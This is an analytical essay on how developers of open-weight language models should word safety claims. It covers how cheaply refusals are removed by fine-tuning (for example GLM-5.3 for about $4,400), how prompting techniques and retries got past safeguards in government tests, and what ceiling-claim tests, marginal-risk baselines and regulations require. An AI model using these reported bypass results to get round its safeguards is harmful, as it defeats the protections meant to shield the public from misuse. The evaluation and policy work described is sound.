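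A claim about a model's original training can become false after fine-tuning if it is worded carelessly. "Our pretraining run excluded virology papers" remains true whatever is done to the model later, but "this model has never seen virology papers" is false of a copy that someone has since trained on them.

Developers often report that they curated training data for safety without testing whether this makes the model resistant to tampering. Casper and colleagues reviewed the technical reports of widely used open models and found that those for NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano and Microsoft's Phi-4 each included a paragraph on this curation but mentioned no tampering tests.

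The fact is still a useful premise in the argument for a ceiling, along with a statement of what data the developer assumes attackers lack.

### What a removal cost is worth

"Our testers removed the refusals for $5,000" remains true even if someone later finds a cheaper method, because it describes a past event. The more reassuring claim, "Removing the refusals costs at least $5,000", is a prediction about everyone else's methods. Outside testers have often overcome tamper-resistant training much sooner than the developers' own results suggested, which is a reason to doubt such predictions. A claim about minimum cost should also state how much of the model's general ability the attacker may lose.

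Even a correct cost figure applies only to the first person to remove the safeguard. If someone spends $5,000 and publishes the modified model, and 10,000 people download it, the cost is 50 cents per person. A tamper-resistant safeguard can therefore delay the first stripped copy, but it offers little protection once that copy is published.

### Rewriting a refusal rate as a ceiling

Suppose a developer has announced that its model refuses 99 per cent of weapons-related requests, and now wants to replace this with a claim that covers modified copies. The model and all the results below are invented.

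"Weapons" is too broad a category because it includes both firearms and pathogens, and a single average across them can hide a serious weakness in either. The developer limits its claim to laboratory work with known biological agents, where it thinks misuse could do the most damage. Chemistry and hacking would each need a separate claim.

It then stops counting refusals and removes them, because anyone else could. What matters now is how good the model's help is.

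The budget should match the most capable actor who might publish a modified copy. The developer settles on $200,000 for computing, $100,000 for data and expert help, and six months' work by a team that has fine-tuned large models before. Like such an actor, the team can use a web browser and a library of scientific papers, try each question 100 times, and train on the outputs of any open model available at the time.

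Working biologists write the test's 200 questions about failed laboratory procedures and keep them unpublished. Specialists score 60 per cent on average. The developer uses that figure as its danger threshold and publishes its reasons so that outsiders can dispute them.

The team's best version scores 44 per cent, a margin of 16 points. Some of this margin may be luck. With 200 questions, the standard error is

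√(0.44 × 0.56 / 200) ≈ 0.035,

or 3.5 percentage points, so the version's true score could plausibly be as high as 51. That leaves nine points. The developer also has results from smaller budgets:

| Computing spent | Best score |
|---|---|
| $2,000 | 35% |
| $20,000 | 41% |
| $200,000 | 44% |

Each tenfold increase in spending added less than the one before. This pattern is better evidence than the final score alone, although it might not hold for a new training method.

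Tse and colleagues describe such simulated attacks as giving tighter upper bounds on what people can extract from a model. Strictly, the best score is a lower bound, so the developer should also state how confident it is that no better attack within the budget would reach 60. If it initially put the chance of a dangerous version within the budget at 20 per cent, and its search had a 70 per cent chance of finding one if it existed, then by the formula given earlier there is still a 7 per cent chance that one exists after the search fails. If the search had only a 50 per cent chance, the figure is 11 per cent. Both inputs are judgements, so it is more honest to publish a range than a single number.

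The finished claim might read:

> On 1 December 2026, the most capable version of this model that we could make scored 44 per cent on 200 unpublished questions about laboratory work with known biological agents. We spent $200,000 on computing, $100,000 on data and expert help, and six months of an experienced team's time. The version did not refuse questions, and it had a browser, a library of papers and 100 attempts at each question. We could train it on the outputs of any open model then available. We treat a score of 60 per cent, the specialists' average, as dangerous. We believe that nobody with the same resources could have reached that score by that date, and we put the chance that we are wrong at 7 to 11 per cent. We will repeat the test by 1 June 2027, or sooner if a much stronger open model or a new training method appears. We make no claim about other weapons or larger budgets.

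This claim is much less catchy than "refuses 99 per cent", but a critic knows exactly how to refute it. The model card can still report the refusal rate as a claim about the signed file.

The new claim's test and threshold are still open to challenge, and more fine-tuning would not settle these objections. The specialists' average may be the wrong threshold, since a novice might benefit from a model that does worse than a specialist. Written questions may also miss the hands-on difficulties of laboratory work, in which case a model that scores above 60 might not be dangerous.

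### How much a release adds

If the best version had scored 67 instead of 44, the developer would have no ceiling claim to make at that threshold. It might still argue that its release makes little difference because similar models are already public. This is a marginal claim. In the earlier notation, the marginal effect of a release is

C_new(B) − C_public(B),

where C_public(B) is the highest score that someone with budget B could already get from other sources.

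Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a fuller framework for such arguments in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The analyst first specifies a threat, then describes the risk that already exists without open models and the existing defences against it. Next, the analyst looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily people could defend against it, and states the remaining uncertainty and assumptions. A difference between two benchmark scores supplies only part of this analysis. For an AI-written phishing campaign, for example, the analyst would also ask how well criminals already write such messages and whether spam filters would catch the new ones just as often.

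Tse and colleagues note that most evaluations still don't systematically compare an open model with existing tools and closed models.

The result depends heavily on what is already public. A model that scores 67 adds 2 points if another open model can reach 65, and 22 if the best alternative reaches 45, even though its weights and what an attacker could do with them are the same in both cases. The order of release also changes the result. If two developers each have a model that scores 67 while the best public model scores 45, the first to release adds 22 points, and the second can then truthfully say that its own release adds nothing. Each therefore has a reason to wait for the other, or to cite the other's announced plans as proof that its own release hardly matters.

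A developer can also make a model look safer by choosing a favorable baseline. Tse and colleagues suggest matching the effort spent on testing and monitoring to a model's position relative to the closed frontier, with lighter measures for models well below it. This is practical for setting priorities, but using closed models as the baseline for added misuse ignores their developers' ability to monitor requests and ban accounts. A fairer baseline is the unguarded help that a person seeking to misuse the model could already get elsewhere, including whatever they could extract from a closed model with jailbreaks.

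### How far open models trail closed ones

How far open models lag behind closed ones indicates how much the choice of baseline matters. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag in hacking at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The shorter figure comes from 70 tasks in areas such as finding software flaws and breaking encryption, with five attempts at each. Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The longer figure comes from simulated networks, where a model has to sustain an attack over many steps. One network takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on these networks as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI regards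 the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or persistence.

General benchmarks show a similar lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported on 29 May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. It measured the lag with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI puts the average gap at 8 ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It had earlier estimated a lag of three months and a gap of 7 points. The lag varies by skill, and on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, open models were about seven months behind.

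These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that the private results could exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies that may serve them badly.

A more basic limitation for a marginal claim is that AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so its lag doesn't describe what fine-tuned copies could do. The tests also gave each model the same number of tokens, although tokens from open models cost much less. By AISI's figures, a full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could buy about 71 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. V4-Pro was clearly weaker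 on those networks, and repeated attempts don't help if the model always gets stuck at the same step. But where attempts vary, the lag may be shorter when models are compared at equal spending than at equal token counts.

### Small steps that add up

Several releases that each add little can together add a lot. Tse and colleagues give this warning about successive releases, each of which looks acceptable by itself. The general scores in Epoch AI's table show how it can happen:

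| Open model | Released | ECI score | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 142.2 | |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | July 2025 | 145.8 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 0.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | 3.4 |

The releases in this list added 9.4 points over eleven months, though none added more than 3.6. The total exceeds the 8-point gap between open models and the closed frontier. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6 an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3, which is much wider than any single step, so each developer could have said that its model was not measurably more capable than the last one. The index measures general ability, not danger, but small gains can add up in the same way on a test of dangerous knowledge.

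Developers can reasonably answer this objection by pointing out that withholding one model doesn't stop another company from releasing a similar one, so it seems unfair to hold one developer responsible for the whole 9.4 points. This addresses how much a single decision changed, but a reader who sees only a series of marginal claims still can't tell whether open models have become dangerous.

Keeping the baseline fixed solves part of the problem. A developer can report the increase over the best model available on some past date, such as 1 January 2026, alongside the increase over the latest one, so that the figures for each new release show more of the total increase. For example, Kimi K2.6 was 3.4 points above Kimi K2.5 but 5.1 above DeepSeek-V3.2, the highest-scoring model in the table from before that date. A developer can also report the distance to an absolute threshold, as in a ceiling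 claim.

### When no inability claim is left

A ceiling claim about one model can fail because people find better ways to train it. For newer models the claim may be unavailable from the start. Let B₀ be the small budget that it takes to remove a model's refusals. If the resulting copy already scores above the danger threshold K, then for every budget of B₀ or more,

C(B) > K.

The developer can't make the claim defensible by choosing a smaller budget, because a ceiling that holds only for people who can't spend $20 or download someone else's modified copy is worthless.

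Attackers may not need to remove a model's refusals to use it for hacking. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused, mainly on reverse-engineering tasks, but a few more attempts got past these refusals. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in a later joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, Kimi K3 helped develop exploits and carry out attacks without refusing.

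The measured lag of 4 to 7 months gives a rough idea of when open models might cross a threshold that closed models have already crossed. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. The lag suggests that open models would reach that level between August and November 2026. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. In the joint test, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models. The lag is more useful for deciding when to test again than for predicting when a safety claim will stop being true.

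The threshold can change. Tse and colleagues argue that whether a capability is tolerable may depend on how well a society can withstand its misuse. If every company that sells synthetic DNA checked its orders properly, a model might need to be more capable before it gave real help to someone making a biological weapon. A developer could then raise K and defend a ceiling that had failed under the old threshold. But the developer would need evidence that the defences work, and raising the threshold just after a model exceeds it will look like an excuse.

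Without such evidence, the developer can still describe how the signed file behaves, how it trained the model, how much effort it takes to remove the safeguards and how much risk the release adds. All four statements may be true even if anyone can make the model dangerous. Tse and colleagues would suspend the release of a model that crosses one of their red lines. A developer that discovers such a crossing only after publishing the weights can withdraw its safety claim, but it can't recall the copies. Protection then depends on defences outside the model.

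## Whether developers should state only claims that survive modification

A developer that can't make a ceiling claim can still truthfully report how often the published file refuses harmful requests. But people will soon be running copies for which that figure is false, so there is a case for leaving it out:

1. Readers take a safety claim to cover the model as people will actually use it.
2. People will foreseeably modify released weights.
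3. A claim that fails under foreseeable modification therefore misleads readers about the risk.
4. Developers should not make claims that mislead readers about risk.
5. Developers should therefore not make claims that fail under foreseeable modification.

If this is right, a model card could report ceilings and facts about training, but not refusal rates.

### People will modify the weights

Few people dispute the second premise. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) reports that the maker of one free tool claims people have used it to create more than 3,500 models that don't refuse requests, and that these models have been downloaded 13 million times. He also says he removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These are his own figures, and one person may account for many downloads.

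Developers of open models accept the point too. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter defending open weights, states that after release "the weights are beyond the original developer's control". Its signatories include Meta, Google, NVIDIA and OpenAI, which all publish open models, so none of them could easily say that it didn't expect people to modify its models.

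Developers can foresee only some modifications. A developer can be sure that someone will remove a popular model's refusals, but not that anyone will spend a million dollars training it in virology. A definition of "foreseeable" modification therefore needs to specify a budget, as does any claim about the upper limit of a model's capabilities.

### Many people run the file as published

The first premise is weaker, because many users never change the model. Newsmax's *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026) describes a study of open models running on computers that anyone could reach over the internet. Over 293 days, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys examined thousands of these installations and found hundreds in which someone had removed the safeguards. They could read the system prompts of about a quarter of the models, and judged that 7.5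 per cent of those prompts could enable harm. The true share of harmful installations may be higher, since criminals have good reason to keep their models off the public internet.

People who run the unmodified model need to know how it behaves. Some harms also come from ordinary use, such as a model encouraging self-harm when a distressed person confides in it. A limit on the model's capabilities does not address that risk, because even a weak model can encourage self-harm.

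The published figure can still be a poor guide to the overall risk. Suppose 1,000 people run the original file, which complies with 1 per cent of harmful requests, and 50 run a modified copy that complies with 95 per cent. If everyone makes one harmful request, the original complies about 10 times and the modified copy about 48 times. The published figure is correct for about 95 per cent of users, but modified copies provide about 83 per cent of the harmful help. In practice that share would probably be higher, because people who look for a modified copy are likely to make more harmful requests.

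So whether the first premise is true depends on the reader. A hospital choosing a model wants to know how its own copy will behave, while a regulator worried about weapons wants to know what anyone could do with the weights.

### When a true figure misleads

The third premise doesn't hold for a claim that states its scope. For example, "The published file refused 99 per cent of these requests" implies nothing about modified copies. Similarly, a car's crash-test rating covers the car as sold, and buyers don't feel misled just because an owner could disconnect the airbags.

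The comparison fails when a developer uses a refusal rate to argue that releasing the weights is safe. Drivers have little reason to disconnect their airbags, but the people whom refusals are meant to stop have strong reason to train the refusals away. The refusal rate is therefore poor evidence that release is safe, however carefully the developer words the claim. It is still good evidence for a company deciding whether to offer its customers the original model.

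A model card can also mislead by omission. If it lists twenty refusal results under "Safety" and none for a modified copy, every line may be true, but readers may still wrongly conclude that the refusals survive modification. The developer could fix this by adding a result for a modified copy instead of deleting the twenty. People who repeat the results may also leave out which version was tested, which is a good reason to print the two kinds of result side by side.

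The fourth premise is hard to reject, but it doesn't favour silence. Rachel Adams of the Global Center on AI Governance told Reuters, in a story Newsmax carried, that labs are not responsible for every later misuse but do have a duty to anticipate foreseeable harms, document risks and provide tools and guidance for reducing them. A developer that documents risks will publish more about its model, including how it behaves by default.

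The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one in its fifth step. Developers should not present a model's default behaviour as evidence that a release is safe, but they may still report it.

### What leaving out default behaviour would cost

Companies that fine-tune open models need the developer's safety figures for the original model as a baseline. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. If a company's fine-tuned copy complies with 20 per cent of unsafe requests, the company can't tell whether its own training caused this unless it knows how often the original complied. Each company could test the original itself, but that would repeat work the developer had already done.

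Developers would also have less reason to train good defaults if they couldn't take credit for them. They would still get some credit from outside tests such as Tech Against Terrorism's, though usually after many customers had chosen a model. But reporting only default behaviour could encourage superficial safeguards. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tests of modified models, developers may be tempted to use such safeguards to game evaluations.

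A bigger problem is that a rule against fragile claims doesn't require developers to say anything. If a model becomes dangerous once someone removes its refusals, the developer can't claim that the model lacks dangerous capabilities. It could leave the safety section of the model card blank and still follow the rule, even though that card's readers would learn the most from a worst-case test.

Taken literally, a rule that developers state only claims that survive modification would also forbid claims about the most a modified model could do, since nobody can prove such a ceiling. The rule would have to allow claims that the developer has good reason to think will survive, and readers can judge those reasons only if the developer publishes the evidence.

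### Reporting default behaviour and worst-case capability separately

Developers can avoid most of these problems by stating separately how the published model behaves and what people can do with it after modifying it. Recent tests of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 show what a statement that covers both might contain.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues tested GLM-5.3 for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), and ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* (2026) reports many of the detailed results. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 56. On a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 took control of the target program in 4 per cent of tasks and Mythos Preview in 6 per cent, while the earlier GLM-5.2 never succeeded.

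The researchers also removed GLM-5.3's refusals, using about 2,200 GPU-hours, which cost about $4,400. The modified model refused only 2 to 12 per cent of harmful requests on three standard tests. It did as well as the original in science, and on some of the hacking tests its scores fell by only a few per cent.

A two-part statement based on these results might read:

The published version of GLM-5.3 refuses some harmful requests, but in simulated tests it took part in harmful hacking tasks 64 per cent of the time under one simple prompting technique and 92 per cent under another. It also built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench. Removing its refusals cost about $4,400 in computing. The modified model took part in harmful hacking tasks 100 per cent of the time and kept most of the original's ability.

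The first part still needs a refusal rate for requests made without prompting tricks. The second part covers only the removal of refusals, so a complete statement would also have to cover worst-case fine-tuning. ITmedia cautions that the three percentages come from different test conditions, and that the last one doesn't mean every attempt to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards will succeed.

Anthropic also competes with Z.AI and sells closed models. Fasano and colleagues report that the same attacks did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. But outsiders can't modify Claude's weights, so the comparison has no Claude equivalent of the figure for the modified GLM-5.3. The capability results have some independent support, because the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model in its assessment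 of 17 September. Z.AI co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, which recommends simulated attacks of this kind, so it is well placed to publish its own figures.

The table compares the two-part statement with the alternatives.

| | Default behaviour only | Only claims that survive modification | Two-part statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital running the original file learns | How its copy is likely to behave | Almost nothing about its behaviour | How its copy is likely to behave |
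| A regulator worried about misuse learns | Very little | The ceiling, if the developer claims one | The ceiling, or that the developer can't claim one |
| If modified copies are dangerous, the developer | Can publish reassuring figures | Can stay silent | Has to report it |
| The developer gets credit for | Refusals, even superficial ones | A low ceiling | Good defaults and a low ceiling |

The two-part statement works only if developers must include both parts. If the second part were optional, developers with the worst results would have the most reason to leave it out.

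### The cost of testing

Small developers may be unable to afford a thorough search of possible modifications. Removing a model's refusals and testing it again is fairly cheap. The 2,200 GPU-hours spent on GLM-5.3 are about 0.1 per cent of the chip time that OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120b. But Casper and colleagues describe exhaustive testing as computationally prohibitive, because an attacker can vary the learning rate, the number of steps, the training method and other settings. Trying 40 settings at $4,400 each would cost $176,000, excluding any expert help.

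One option is to require less of developers whose models are less capable. The lower requirement has to depend on what the model can do rather than on the developer's size or the model's cost, because distillation lets a small company give a cheap model much of a stronger model's skill.

Many small developers also start from another developer's open model, and they can sometimes rely on its ceiling. Suppose the original developer has good evidence that nobody with $200,000 can push its model past a danger threshold. A start-up spends $5,000 adapting that model and publishes the result. If someone then spends up to $195,000 on the start-up's version, the total is still within $200,000, so the original ceiling should apply. This works only if the start-up's data and expertise were within what the original developer assumed. A biology company with private laboratory records would need to run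 its own test.

### What publication tells attackers

A worst-case report could help people who want to make a model dangerous. Developers can leave out the most sensitive part, the training data and methods that produced the most dangerous version, because the budget, the test and the score are enough to support the claim. Reporting that someone can remove a model's refusals reveals little when thousands of modified models are already online.

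The objection to publishing the score is harder to dismiss, because attackers can use the score to find the model most worth modifying. A developer could give the full results to a government institute or an outside evaluator, and tell the public only whether the model stayed below the threshold. Readers then can't see how close the model came to the threshold, which was also METR's complaint about OpenAI's biology thresholds. For a model that stays well below the threshold, publishing the score is probably worth the small risk. If the model fails the test before release, the developer can withhold the weights so attackers can't download them.

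The objection that a ceiling can't be proved also applies to other safety claims. A refusal rate measured on 1,000 prompts doesn't prove how the model will answer the next million. Readers accept such estimates when the developer describes the test and its uncertainty, and they can treat ceilings the same way.

### What developers have published

Few developers have published anything like the second part. Casper and colleagues reviewed the reports for ten widely downloaded open language models released in 2025, each from a different organisation. Six reports mentioned choosing training data for safety, but only the gpt-oss report described tests of modified versions. None mentioned tamper-resistant training or release in stages. The researchers point out that developers may have taken such measures without reporting them.

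Competition hasn't quickly led other developers to match OpenAI's published evaluations of gpt-oss. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations. They also criticise OpenAI for relying on its own internal framework without external oversight. That criticism is slightly unfair, since METR and others reviewed OpenAI's method, but those reviewers could not decide whether the company released the model.

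Organizations other than the developers have supplied much of the public evidence on the open models of 2026. AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, and it tested Kimi K3 with its American counterpart, CAISI. Anthropic and CAISI tested GLM-5.3. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, a step that none of the ten 2025 reports mentioned. Meta's risk report covers the closed Muse Spark, so it can't serve as the second part of a statement about the open version.

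Outside testing often happens after release, when the developer can no longer withdraw the weights. Casper and colleagues say that some major developers of open models also put legal or technical obstacles in the way of good-faith safety tests.

### What the rules ask for

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety protocols for frontier models, according to Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which supported the bill. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This comes close to writing the fourth premise into law. A developer could probably publish a refusal rate for one identified file, but it might break the law by saying "Our model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon" if it knew that modified copies could. SB 53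 largely lets developers choose their own tests, though, so it doesn't guarantee a worst-case test result. New York's RAISE Act places similar duties on large developers.

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI deals with modification more directly. Signatories agree to make the safeguards on models that pose systemic risk withstand attacks, including fine-tuning, and to take account of how they release those models. This standard is very hard to meet for open-weight models because refusals don't survive fine-tuning.

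The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also cover people who modify a model. They generally become responsible for it as a new model only if they use more than a third of the computing used to train the original. That would be about 700,000 chip-hours for gpt-oss-120b, while removing GLM-5.3's refusals took 2,200. Someone who publishes a copy of a large model with its refusals removed will therefore almost never take on a developer's duties under this rule.

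Size thresholds leave another gap. The EU presumes systemic risk when a model's training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and SB 53 counts a model as frontier above 10²⁶. Gpt-oss-120b has the most detailed published worst-case test of any open model, but at the chip speed assumed earlier, OpenAI used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train it, which is below both thresholds.

In January 2025, the US standards agency NIST issued voluntary draft guidance on misuse. The guidance emphasises marginal risk, so a developer who follows it may make a claim that depends heavily on the baseline chosen for comparison.

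### The public dispute over open weights

The companies that signed the July 2026 letter were mainly trying to prevent restrictions on open models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open model that approached the performance of American ones, prompted the campaign. AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026) reports that the Trump administration was considering sanctions on Chinese developers of open models over alleged theft of American technology. Some lawmakers had also proposed requiring a "kill switch" for AI models. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model could try to remove its kill switch, just as they could try to remove its refusals.

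About two dozen companies and groups signed the letter at first. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports that the number had reached 235 by 2 August, with OpenAI among the later signatories. OpenAI's support was notable because, two days before the letter's date, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described the company as siding with Anthropic on the issue.

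The letter's signatories argue that open weights increase competition and let organisations keep control of their data. They also argue that open weights improve safety, because defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use and outside researchers can find weaknesses that a developer missed. Closed models, they add, can fail in ways that nobody outside the company can see, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. These are good reasons to publish weights, and they don't depend on anyone believing that refusals will last. The letter also calls for rigorous evaluation and red teaming, so its signatories could publish worst-case results for their own models without contradicting their position.

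Anthropic did not sign the letter. In its response, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agreed with the letter about access, competition and customers' control, but doubted that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. He worries most about biology, because an attacker might weaponise a virus quickly while a defence would take years. He wants mandatory tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and would exempt less capable ones such as those from start-ups and universities. He accepts that such testing would have to be global to work.

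Critics see a commercial motive behind scrutiny of open models. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among those who say it could become regulatory capture, according to Axios, with rules meant to improve safety protecting the largest companies from competitors. Closed-model companies do stand to gain from such rules, and the risk of capture is greatest if every small developer has to pay for a full worst-case test. Applying the same capability threshold to open and closed models would reduce that risk, as would having someone other than a rival company run the tests.

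The two sides disagree less about testing than about what should follow from it. The signatories want protections tied to demonstrated harms. Amodei wants tests to determine whether open models pose a greater risk and whether developers can reduce it. A worst-case result falls between these positions because it shows that a model has a dangerous capability, but not that anyone has used it to cause harm.

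Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered approach in which more capable models must meet stricter conditions before release. Evaluators would judge whether a model at a given level is safe to publish under current conditions, or which safeguards it would need first. The worst-case part of a two-part statement would be the natural basis for that decision. For the most capable models, Özcan and colleagues suggest that only verified users might get the weights, and only for approved purposes. A single leak would make the weights public, so the developer would still have to find out beforehand what a modified copy could do.
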